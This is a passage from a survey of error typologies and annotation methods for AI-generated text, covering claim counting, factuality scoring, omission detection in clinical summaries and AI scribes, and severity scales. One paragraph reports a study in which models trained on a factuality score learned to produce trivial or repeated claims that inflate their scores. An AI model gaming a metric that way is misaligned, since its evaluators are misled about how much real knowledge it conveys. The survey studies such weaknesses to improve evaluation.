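Newer typologies for general-purpose chatbots put stylistic faults alongside errors of fact. Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025), in *REPA*, had three native speakers compare two model answers to each of 1,003 Russian prompts. There were ten categories:

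- following the request, factuality and relevance;
- repetition, fluency and switching into another language;
- contradiction, harmfulness, sudden interruption and unjustified refusal.

For each category, the annotators chose the better answer, or rated both as good or both as bad. These judgments produce a ranking of models for each fault, but not a count of faults.

At least two of the three annotators agreed on fluency for 96% of pairs, compared with 90% for relevance and 89% for which answer was better overall. This is a lenient measure of agreement, and it will be high for any fault that rarely occurs. Still, the fluency figure is no evidence that style is unusually hard to agree on.

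The main objection to style categories is that they count departures from the guideline writers' preferences as errors, even though readers disagree about whether a given sentence is flowery or vivid. Chang and colleagues chose not to weight their categories for a related reason. They considered grammar errors objectively definable, but saw no clear way to rank the importance of the other categories. If developers trained a model on one team's list of stylistic faults, its writing would reflect that team's taste for every user.

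Readers penalize poor style even when they are asked to rate coherence. Goyal and colleagues had crowd workers rate the coherence of whole summaries, then compared each rating with the errors that worker had marked. The ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the number of language errors (−0.34) than with the number of coherence errors (−0.26). Abrupt scene changes had almost no effect on the ratings, although they are one of the clearest differences between machine-written and human-written summaries.

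Style affects overall ratings and preferences even when a typology leaves it out. Users who don't care about style can ignore it only if it has its own category.

The objection does show that "flowery" and "wooden" are poor definitions. Each stylistic fault needs a test that a second reader can repeat. Dou and colleagues suggest a "generic" label for dialogue that is coherent and correct but adds no information. Chang and colleagues found similar filler in book summaries, including a sentence about the characters' "resilience and determination". To test for such filler, an annotator could ask whether the sentence would fit a summary of a different novel equally well.

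### Categories that models now rarely trigger

Grammar and spelling errors were already rare in GPT-4's output in 2023. The "language" category in *BooookScore*, which also includes ambiguous wording, accounts for less than one error per 100 sentences. The strongest current models also seldom produce garbled fragments, break off mid-word or ignore a direct question, all of which have categories in the older schemes or in *REPA*. For these models, one "language" category is enough. Separate categories remain useful for small models, such as those in *REPA*, which had at most 13 billion parameters.

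Abrupt jumps and unexplained characters have probably become less common too, because models can now read a whole book at once. Chang and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they used GPT-4 to check each sentence of Claude 2's summaries for their eight types of error. When Claude 2 updated its summary after every 2,000 or so tokens (words or parts of words), 78.6% of its sentences were free of these errors. When it updated after every 88,000 tokens, 90.9% were.

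The version that read longer passages had a different weakness. It left out important events from the beginning or middle of a book. Its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, omitted the first generation's whole story. Readers who had not read the book could not have marked this omission, and the summary would still have scored well for coherence.

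## Deciding what counts as one error

An error count needs a defined unit. Without one, two annotators can agree on what is wrong with a text and still report different totals, for example if one counts a repeated mistake twice and the other counts it once.

### Four possible units

An evaluator can count marked spans, faulty sentences, extracted claims or corrections. An extracted claim is a short statement that a person or model takes from the text to check. A correction is the smallest change that repairs a fault. For summary X, which gives the wrong methotrexate dose twice, the total ranges from two to six depending on the unit. The table assumes that each fault is in a separate sentence.

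| Unit | Dose error | All errors in X | Faults left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked span | 2 | 5 | Missing allergy |
| Faulty sentence | 2 | 5 | Missing allergy |
| Extracted claim, counting repeats | 2 | 3 | Missing allergy, repeated sentence, style |
| Extracted claim, merging repeats | 1 | 2 | Missing allergy, repeated sentence, style |
| Correction, counting every edit | 2 | 6 | None |
| Correction, counting each underlying fault once | 1 | 5 | None |

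The sentence count also depends on how the text is divided into sentences. If the wordy phrase and the second dose were in the same sentence, the count would fall from five to four.

Counting every edit suits a study of how much editing a text needs. For comparing or diagnosing models, the last row is a better default, because X contains one wrong fact about the dose, however often it appears. The annotation should still list both places, because an editor who corrects only one leaves a dangerous instruction in the text.

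### How claim splitting changes a factuality score

FActScore is a widely used claim-based score. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes it, a model splits a text into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information, and checks them against a knowledge source. The score is the fraction of facts that are supported, so every fact has equal weight.

A text's factuality score depends partly on how the text is split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied seven splitting methods to the same biographies, written by 12 language models. The methods produced averages of 20.2 to 43.5 claims per biography, and the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method based on a grammatical parser, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". The other six methods scored between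 33.0% and 35.3%.

Those six percentages are close, but the underlying counts differ. The methods that produced the most and the fewest claims both scored 33.0%, so the first would have reported roughly twice as many unsupported claims as the second. A percentage is therefore safer than a count for comparing studies that split their texts differently.

Scoring a large claim as a single unit can hide the fact that it is partly accurate. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the whole sentence is one claim, a wrong year makes all of it false. *TriQua* counts the core statement and each qualifier as separate units, so a wrong year affects only one of the three.

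The team compared TriQua's scores with human ones for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Across five models, the average gap was about 0.08 when units were scored separately and between 0.09 and 0.10 when each claim passed or failed as a whole. The human scores were based on atomic facts, which gave the smaller units an advantage.

Smaller units also make equal weighting harder to defend. "Takes methotrexate 15 mg daily" has the right drug, the right amount and the wrong frequency. TriQua would count two of its three units as correct, although taking that dose daily could kill the patient.

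Splitting can also remove words that a claim needs. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that generic splitting often weakens expressions of doubt and attribution. For example, "the patient reports that the rash has cleared" might become "the rash has cleared". For short claims, splitting may not help. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied the evidence for each claim, one model scored 87.6% F1 on whole claims and 83.5% on claims split with TriQua. A larger model scored 86.2% and 85.9%.

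Repetition can raise a factuality score. X states twice that the patient will return in three months, so a checker that counts repeats credits it with two supported claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *CORE* that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could easily get over 80% of their claims supported without conveying any substantial knowledge.

Their remedy is to select claims before checking them. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the method keeps claim *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *w*ᵢ measure how informative the claim is. The method maximizes Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 whenever either claim implies the other. At most one claim from such a pair can count, and obvious claims such as "Biden is a human" add almost nothing to the sum.

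*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, treats two claims as duplicates if they convey the same fact in different words or if one completely covers the other, but not if they contain different details. Human annotators could also follow this rule. Under this rule, "continue methotrexate every day" repeats the frequency in "takes methotrexate 15 mg daily", so X makes one false claim about the dose.

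Occasional mistakes in splitting seem to matter less than the choice of unit. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 segments. Correcting them changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

### Thomson and Reiter's protocol

Thomson and Reiter (2020) set out a procedure for counting errors by the corrections a text needs in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. They tested it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three systems generated from game statistics.

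1. Candidates annotate a text whose errors the researchers already know. Those who find at least 70% of the errors qualify.
2. Three qualified annotators separately mark everything in a report that is untrue or that they cannot check. For each error, they give a correction and one of six categories: number, name, word, context, not checkable or other.
3. If there are several ways to correct a sentence, they choose the one that needs the fewest corrections.
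4. The researchers merge the three lists by majority. They ignore trivial differences in span, such as "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics".

For example, a report states that Lou Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds. Those figures belong to Solomon Hill, while Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. Correcting the name takes one change and correcting the figures takes two, so the annotator records one name error. But if both numbers in a score of "30-20" are wrong, they count as two errors because each needs its own correction.

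The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report. For 397 of these, a majority agreed on the category. In 103 of the 397, the third annotator had marked nothing, usually because they had missed the error. Using five annotators instead of three made little difference in trials. Each report cost about $30 in fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

Finding the fewest corrections can be difficult. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a sentence that credits a long list of statistics to "Dwyane Dragic" of the Raptors. Two annotators changed the name to Goran Dragic, who played for the opposing team, and marked seven errors. The third changed it to Lou Williams and marked nine. Seven is the right total under the rule, but annotators can't be expected to test every possible reading. The 2021 guidelines set an order of preference among categories, with names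 first and numbers second.

Automatic checkers may not follow the same rule. In a 2020 test by Thomson and Reiter, a checker usually reported several wrong numbers where people had recorded one wrong name. The researchers had to match these cases by hand before they could measure the checker's accuracy.

### Rules for hard cases

Thomson and Reiter left several cases unresolved. The rules below extend the idea of counting corrections to cover them.

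**One false premise with several consequences.** Suppose X also stated that the patient takes 105 mg of methotrexate a week. This is wrong, but it follows from the incorrect daily dose of 15 mg. If the later statement would be right if the earlier one were true, the annotator should link it to the first error and not count it again. A weekly total of 150 mg would be a separate error, because the arithmetic is wrong too.

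The same test applies to pronouns. A report names the Bucks as the team in the lead when it should name the Lakers, then refers to the Bucks as "they". The pronoun would be right if the name were, so this counts as one error. The consequences of an error should still be recorded, because an editor has to fix them and one of them may be more harmful than the original error.

A single span can contain two faults. For example, a report says that a player "led the bench" when he had started the game and played poorly. Some annotators marked one error and others two. The faults count as two errors if repairing one would leave the other. Replacing "bench" with "starters" would still leave the false claim that he led, so the annotator should mark two overlapping spans. If one replacement repairs both faults, they count as one error, and the guidelines' order of priority determines its category.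 Some schemes, including the one Wu and colleagues use, do not allow overlapping spans, so they can lose a fault in such cases.

Two statements that are misleading only in combination count as one error, even if several sentences separate them. For example, one report says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. The annotator should mark the words that an editor would change and link them to the passage that makes them misleading. A checker that reads each sentence separately cannot find such errors, and one of the systems in the 2021 exercise had this limitation.

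A contradiction that could be fixed by changing either of two details counts as one error. For example, "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if the team changes to the 76ers or if the player changes to Josh Richardson. The annotator should record both corrections, and a comparison between annotators should accept either. If a dataset needs a single span, the guidelines can specify the later one, here "the Heat". Two sentences that contradict each other also count as one error if no source shows which is wrong.

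**A whole fabricated paragraph.** Suppose X ended with an eight-claim paragraph about a knee operation that the record never mentions. An editor can delete the paragraph in one step, but counting it as one error would give it the same weight as the invented drive to the clinic. Counting eight errors would treat one invention as eight unrelated mistakes. The annotator should mark one fabricated passage and record the number of claims in it, so that a scoring formula can account for its size. If any of the passage is worth keeping, the annotator should mark the faults separately instead.

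Garbled text needs similar treatment. Thomson and Reiter considered a "nonsense" category for sentences with too many errors to separate, such as one containing the phrase "a commanding Game 1 loss". They rejected it, partly because it was hard to define. The boundary may be clearer if annotators ask whether an editor could keep any part of the sentence.

### Comparing the errors that people and models mark

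Annotators can report similar totals but mark different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same task, but their spans overlapped with an F1 of only about 0.34, or 0.20 when the categories also had to match. Two models, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, marked 85 and 258 errors. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

Kappa does not work for this comparison because it requires every annotator to label the same fixed list of items, and these annotators choose which spans to mark. Kasner and colleagues therefore measured how many characters the spans shared. They also judged a sample of the annotations themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one.

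They considered 49.5% of 216 model annotations fully correct. The sample covered news articles containing propaganda and texts based on data. They then judged 108 annotations by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, all on texts based on data, and considered 45.3% correct. Some of the other annotations identified a real fault but put it in the wrong category.

Even the correct model annotations had only a 24% overlap with human annotations of the same category, or 51% regardless of category. A low score against human annotations can therefore mean that the model found real errors the human annotators missed. The comparison used models from early 2025 or before. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the stronger models.

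*JuICE* (2026) reduces this problem by having native speakers check every span, including those that models proposed. It covers cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 long answers and merges overlapping annotations of the same issue. The best of ten judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51, and no judge found more than 48% of the errors people had marked. Many of these errors concern connotation or local custom, so judges may do better on errors they can check against a source text.

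A model can mark a span by copying the text and inserting tags, giving numerical positions, or quoting the faulty words. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) found tagging the most robust across four tasks. Quotations are ambiguous when text repeats. If a judge quotes "She will return in three months", software cannot determine which copy in X the quotation refers to.

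### Missed errors in longer texts

Model judges tend to report fewer errors the more text they read at once. Domhan and Zhu found this in *Same evaluation, more tokens* by giving judges the same translations as short segments (103 tokens on average), whole documents (507) and groups of five documents (2,713). When Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed whole documents, its error lists averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 1,000 when it assessed the segments of each document separately. One possible reason is that models rarely write such long answers. Domhan and Zhu found that 99% of ordinary chat replies had fewer than 516 tokens.

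They tested three remedies:

- **Longer examples.** Adding five annotated examples of about the same length as the test text hardly helped.
- **One sentence at a time.** The judge receives the whole document but assesses a single sentence in each request. With groups of five documents, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at ranking pairs of translation systems from 72.6% to 86.6%. The run took 156 minutes instead of 46.
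- **Training on mixed lengths.** After training on annotated texts of all three lengths, GPT-4o reported a more consistent number of errors. It marked fewer errors in short texts than with other methods but still ranked systems well, so a longer list is not always a better one.

Assessing one sentence at a time is the easiest remedy to adopt, but it would count X's dose error twice and cannot detect the omission of a whole sentence. Assessors should therefore make a second pass to merge repeated errors and link related ones, and check separately for omissions.

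More recent results suggest that length is still a problem. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. F1 was 58% to 60% on short research reports but 10% to 17% on company bylaws and prospectuses, the longest types. The document types also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap.

Judging overall quality may depend less on length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with experts'. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with 78% of the experts' comparisons of content in scientific surveys averaging almost 29,000 tokens. For creative writing averaging 3,500 tokens, it agreed with 58%. A judge can apparently recognize the better of two long texts without finding every error in either.

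### Why caps hide differences between bad texts

Some protocols limit how many errors an annotator can mark. Freitag and colleagues, for example, asked translators to mark at most the five most severe errors in a segment. A cap saves time and prevents one garbled passage from dominating an average, but it hides differences between bad texts. A paragraph with six errors and one with twelve both receive five marks, so a developer who halves the number of errors sees no improvement in the count.

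The three basketball systems averaged 15.0, 20.3 and 20.9 errors per report. If at most five errors were counted per report, and every report had at least five, all three systems would average five. The systems described different games, so the original averages don't rank them fairly either, but the cap would make it impossible to compare them at all.

Caps on the number of errors recorded also distort the mix of categories. Annotators who keep only the most severe errors drop the minor ones from bad texts but keep them in good texts. Style errors could then seem to become more common as a model improves. A judge that lists only a few of the errors in a long document has a similar effect, even without a cap.

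It is therefore better to record every error and apply any cap later, when calculating the score.

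## Recording what the text leaves out

An omission has no words to mark, so an annotator needs a place to record it and a standard for what the text should have contained.

Translation schemes differ in where annotators mark an omission. The MQM guidelines in *TEaR* (2024) let annotators mark the missing content in the source sentence, and those in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) provide a placeholder word, "MISSING", for them to mark. Annotators for *SiniticMTError* (2025), a translation dataset, add the missing content to the translation and then mark it. For long answers, Sachdeva and colleagues had specialists highlight the incomplete passage and explain what it lacked.

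For a summary, the standard is usually harder to settle than the place.

### Four ways to record an omission

The table applies four methods to the penicillin allergy missing from summary X.

| Method | Who sets the standard | Result for the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the source text | The annotator, one sentence at a time | The annotator marks the allergy in the record as important and not covered. |
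| Check a list of required points | Whoever writes the list | X fails the item "penicillin allergy", if the list has one. |
| Compare with a reference text | Whoever wrote the reference | X has an omission only if the reference mentions the allergy. |
| Rank two outputs by completeness | Each rater | X may lose to a summary that mentions the allergy. If neither does, the ranking reveals nothing. |

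**Marking the source** can reveal omissions that nobody anticipated, but not content that the source itself lacks, such as a warning the doctor should have given. It also takes a lot of reading. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as an important source sentence that the summary does not cover. When two clinicians applied this definition separately, the omissions they identified overlapped with an F1 of 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.72 for conversations with patients.

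Bedi and colleagues also built a tool that shows clinicians the sentences most likely to be omissions. To recover about 90% of omissions, the tool had to show 26% to 29% of the sentences in the two shorter types of source, but 62% to 72% in the three longer types. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50% of omissions on their own and 60% with the tool, without taking longer.

**A list of required points** holds every text to the same standard, but it misses anything its writer did not foresee. Models now write some of these lists. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro lists the key facts of a conversation and then reviews its own list, and people decide whether to keep the facts it rejects. A summary's completeness is the share of key facts it contains.

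Model judges and experts can differ on what an answer must include. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinicians on answers to medical questions. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only about a quarter of cases. For one answer, the clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. The judges also flagged many gaps that the clinicians considered unimportant. The strongest judge tested was GPT-5 Mini, so newer models may match clinicians better.

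A reference text is convenient if one already exists. The guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) use the human-written minutes of a meeting to define what was worth recording. If the minute-taker forgot a decision, the guidelines don't count it as an omission when a summary leaves it out, and they count it as unimportant content when a summary includes it.

Such gaps are common in medical references. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one collection, missing facts accounted for 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies of all grades.

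Ranking outputs requires no list or reference. Liu and colleagues asked raters to score six summaries on whether they captured what a knowledgeable reader would consider essential, and then to rank them overall. The ranking shows which summaries are better but doesn't identify what they omit.

For a document like X, it is probably best to combine the first two methods. A short list can cover what every clinic note needs, such as allergies and current medicines, and an annotator can then search the record for anything else important. For each omission, the annotator should quote the relevant line of the record and note where the fact belongs in the summary, so that a second reader can check it quickly.

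### Omissions and justified brevity

A missing fact is an omission only if the intended reader needed it. DeLucia and colleagues consider an answer incomplete if the missing information could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. Leaving out the penicillin allergy meets this test for harm, unlike leaving out the patient's drive to the clinic. Outside medicine, an annotator can ask whether the missing fact would change what the reader understands or decides.

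Measures that reward a text for keeping everything cannot make this distinction. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a similarity measure trained to reward keeping nearly all facts. When the researchers used it to compare news summaries with their source articles, its scores correlated with experts' ratings of factual consistency at only 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the model they started from. The measure may have given accurate summaries low scores because they were short.

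People and models can have several reasons for rejecting a proposed omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted errors in clinic notes drafted by three AI scribes. A panel of models reviewed each proposed error under instructions to reject it if there was a defensible reason. Another model pass then examined 40 rejected omissions:

- in 42.5% of cases, the missing fact was not important enough;
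- in 22.5%, a note of that kind did not need it;
- in 25%, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note;
- in 7.5%, the rejection was a mistake;
- in the one remaining case, the conversation had never contained the fact.

A fact that is missing from its expected place but appears elsewhere in the text needs its own rule. If a patient summary mentions an allergy only in a paragraph about a past infection, a doctor who checks only the list of allergies will miss it. The annotator should mark that sentence as misplaced, because the editor needs to move or repeat information that is already there.

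### Missing facts and missing qualifications

A missing qualification usually leaves a statement that is too strong. Suppose the doctor told the patient to continue methotrexate unless she developed a fever, and the summary included the instruction without the condition. An annotator could mark the instruction, because omitting the condition changes its meaning. The missing allergy does not change the meaning of any sentence in X.

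Studies classify lost qualifications differently. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) counts them as omissions, and 24 of its 80 test cases are of this kind. Fox and colleagues, in their audit of reference notes, counted missing facts separately from lost expressions of uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" becomes a definite diagnosis. Omission rates from such studies are therefore not directly comparable.

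A lost qualification is an omission under the repair rule of Huidrom and Belz, because adding words repairs it. It should still have its own label, attached to the statement that is too strong, so that analysts can group it with either omissions or factual errors.

Karkehabadi and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a summary covers a particular fact or qualification without searching the summary for it. They replace the fact in the source with a plausible alternative, for example changing "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measure how much less probable the summary becomes to a language model:

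Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

*S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the altered source and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Δ should be large if the summary contains the fact and small if it omits it.

The researchers used AUC to measure how well Δ separated the two kinds of summary. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen faulty text worse than a randomly chosen sound one, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaging Δ over several alternatives gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 on four models, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method they tried. However, rewording the source without changing its meaning also altered the summary's probability. When the researchers corrected the single-alternative version for this effect, its AUC was only 0.59 to 0.62. The user also has to decide which facts to test, so the method still requires a standard.

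### Omissions by AI scribes

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits to five AI scribes. Two clinical experts had listed the key elements of each visit, and the researchers graded each scribe's notes against the list. On average, 26.3% of the elements were missing or wrong. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors (95% confidence interval 70.0% to 83.3%).

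Two of the five scribes omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, the same kind of fault as the one in X. Four of the scribes averaged 446 to 516 words per note and omitted 13% to 19% of the key elements, while the scribe with the shortest notes averaged 271 words and omitted 34%. Brevity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because that scribe also recorded more incorrect information than the others.

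Only 36% of elements were correct in all five notes, while 4% were missing or wrong in all five. Raters who just compared the notes with one another could easily have overlooked that 4%.

The tests ended in February 2025, and more recent results differ. In the 2026 census by Fox and colleagues, three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations. Omissions were only 23.1% of the errors that reviewers upheld. This may be partly because the strict reviewers favoured errors they could settle by looking at the text. They upheld 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, but 6% of the proposed omissions.

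Fox and colleagues also had a model review some of the candidates again under a lenient instruction. It upheld 79% of them, compared with 9% under the strict one. But omissions made up only 22% to 34% of the upheld errors across the four review standards they compared, so leniency alone does not explain the gap between 23% and 76%. The products, consultations and methods of finding errors also differed. A list of required elements prompts a grader to look for each omission, but an invented detail may not correspond to anything on the list.

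The share of notes with an omission may be easier to compare. It was 15.4% in the census, and in a pilot cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians who reviewed their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18%.

### Why model judges miss omissions

The August 2026 study of model judges by Fox and colleagues used 500 pairs of clinic notes, each pair identical except for one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. The researchers tested eight simple judge designs, which varied in whether they checked completeness as well as accuracy, whether they returned a verdict or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times.

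The best design gave the worse score to the note with added or altered content in 94% of pairs, counting each tie as half. For omissions, the figure was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In ordinary use, a judge has no correct version of the note to compare with. Without one, the same design had an AUC of 0.575 on omissions. Its AUC was 0.811 on MEDEC, an outside collection of clinical texts with wrong statements that physicians had labelled. The two figures come from different collections, and MEDEC has no source transcripts, so the paired results are better evidence that omissions are harder to detect.

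The likely cause is that an omission gives a judge no text to point to. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine. Models were poor at identifying text removed from a document but did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. An evaluator can't insert those placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are.

Fox and colleagues tried rewording the prompt, combining several verdicts and optimizing the prompt automatically, but none of these methods detected omissions well enough to be usable. The yes-or-no judges that also checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions and 32% of complete notes.

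What helped was to turn the search for omissions into a series of specific checks:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each one.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

The researchers also tried a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them, and they gave the judge enough room to reason. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight simple designs.

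| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The single prompt catches more omissions than the separate steps and costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45, but someone still has to work out what is missing.

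Checking for each critical fact matters because an average hides a single omission. By the judge's count, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a planted omission contained 92.9%. In one test, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of those with omissions, while flagging notes that lacked any critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same share of false alarms.

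A physician reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best simple judge disagreed, including one that omitted an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The physician agreed with the separate steps every time, without knowing which method had given which verdict. But the physician was one of the study's authors, and ten notes are a small sample.

Both methods miss most omissions, particularly when another part of the note repeats the fact. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. False alarms were much more common on real notes by AI scribes, at 22% for the separate steps and 44% for the single prompt. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the census had missed or rejected. Either way, users would need to set new thresholds on their own notes.

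Checking a text against a list of facts does not reveal invented claims, so this check needs to run alongside a judge that looks for factual errors.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

Making and checking lists of facts takes a lot of work when the source is a whole hospital stay. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead learn what belongs in a summary from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used.

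One study used 5,000 hospital admissions, whose notes contain 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the "brief hospital course", the clinician's narrative of the stay in the discharge summary. This narrative directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict, from a sentence's wording, position and context, whether a clinician would have included its content.

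For a new admission, this model ranks every sentence and keeps the top 100. A language model checks those against the AI-written summary, and the system reports the ones that the summary does not cover. In symbols, the reported omissions are

*O* = Top₁₀₀(*S*) ∩ {*s* : coverage(*s*) = 0}

where *S* is the set of sentences in the record and a coverage of 0 means that the summary neither states nor indirectly reflects sentence *s*.

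The table shows how well different methods separated the sentences clinicians had used from the rest, in 750 admissions set aside for testing.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.593 |
| Statistical model of the words used | 0.767 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to judge importance | 0.806 |
| OmitEHR | 0.828 |

OmitEHR's small lead over GPT-5-mini may arise because GPT-5-mini produced the labels for both training and testing. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR scored 0.820 and GPT-5-mini 0.857, not a significant difference.

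A review of 25 AI-written summaries provides stronger evidence. For each summary, two clinicians examined the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from OmitEHR and the ten from a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, compared with 83 of 250 for the other version. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's candidates and 17 of the other version's. The review included no decoys, so it is unclear how readily the clinicians would have accepted a false omission.

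Checking a summary with OmitEHR took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same language model judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much and took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. Labelling the 5,000 admissions cost a further $678, paid once. OmitEHR's language-model costs do not grow with the number of sentences in the record, because the language model checks at most 100 of them.

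That limit also restricts what OmitEHR can find. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences that the labels marked as relevant.

### Whether OmitEHR copies past gaps

OmitEHR ranks a fact highly if clinicians usually included similar facts, so it can learn what they tend to miss as well as what they consider important. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may lack important information.

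Occasional omissions should do little harm. If most clinicians mention a new blood thinner and a few forget, the model will probably still rank it highly. Habitual omissions are a greater risk. Suppose that clinicians leave allergies out of the hospital course because the discharge summary lists them elsewhere. The model would learn to rank allergies low. If a hospital then used it to check standalone summaries like X, the penicillin allergy might not rank in the top 100.

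The available evidence does not show how often this happens. The audit of reference notes by Fox and colleagues shows that clinicians leave out many facts, but it covered consultations rather than hospital stays and did not separate habitual omissions from lapses. The clinicians who tested OmitEHR judged only the candidates it had found. In a direct test, clinicians would read complete records, about 580 sentences per admission, and mark the essential facts. Researchers could then see which kinds the model ranks too low. Until then, a hospital could check a fixed list of items, including allergies and current medicines, regardless of how the model ranks them.

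## Setting severity levels

Evaluators mean different things by a "serious" error, and the choice of meaning can reverse the order of the errors in summary X.

### Four meanings of severity

Dou and colleagues grade severity mainly by how hard the text is to read. Text at the middle of their three levels is understandable but difficult, and text at the highest is very hard to understand.

Freitag and colleagues base severity mainly on meaning. An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent part of the text. It is minor if a reader would notice it without being misled.

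*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, June 2026), a study of factual mistakes by language models, scores answers from 0 to 4. Most levels depend on how badly an answer would mislead someone who relied on it.

*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) bases the severity of errors in optical character recognition, which converts images of text into editable text, on whether a reader could notice and repair them. A reader can easily correct "strategicallv" to "strategically" but has no sign that the agency acronym ACFD should be AGFD.

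The grades in the table come from applying each definition literally to the errors in X. Wang's scale is for whole answers, so using it to grade individual errors is an adaptation, and another annotator's grades might differ by a level.

| Error in X | Hard to read (1–3) | Changes the meaning | Misleads the reader (0–4) | Hard to notice and repair (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily methotrexate dose | 1 | Major | 2.5 | 4 |
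| Missing penicillin allergy | No text to grade | Major | 2.0 | 4 |
| Repeated sentence | 1 | Minor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Invented drive to the clinic | 1 | Minor | 3.5 | 4 |
| "Is desirous of" | 1 | Minor | 0 | 0 |

Reading difficulty barely separates these errors. An annotator who had to rank them by it would put the wordy phrase and the repeated sentence first, because the dangerous dose is easy to read. The drive scores high in the last column because nothing in X shows that the model invented it. It also outranks the dose on Wang's scale, where only invented information can receive the top two levels.

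The last column also depends on who is reading. A patient would probably accept the daily dose, while a pharmacist would probably question it.

For a text that people rely on, severity should usually mean how badly an error would mislead the intended reader about something that matters. Annotators can separately record how hard the error makes the text to read and how easy the error is to notice. Recording how noticeable errors are helps in deciding which ones a person should check, since readers will catch the obvious ones themselves.

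A severity level that combines several criteria loses information. The MQM instructions in *Error Span Annotation* list seriously changed meaning, difficulty of reading and reduced usability as criteria for a major error. An analyst who sees only the label "major" cannot tell whether the translation gave the wrong dose of a medicine or contained a sentence that was hard to read.

### Writing levels with anchor examples

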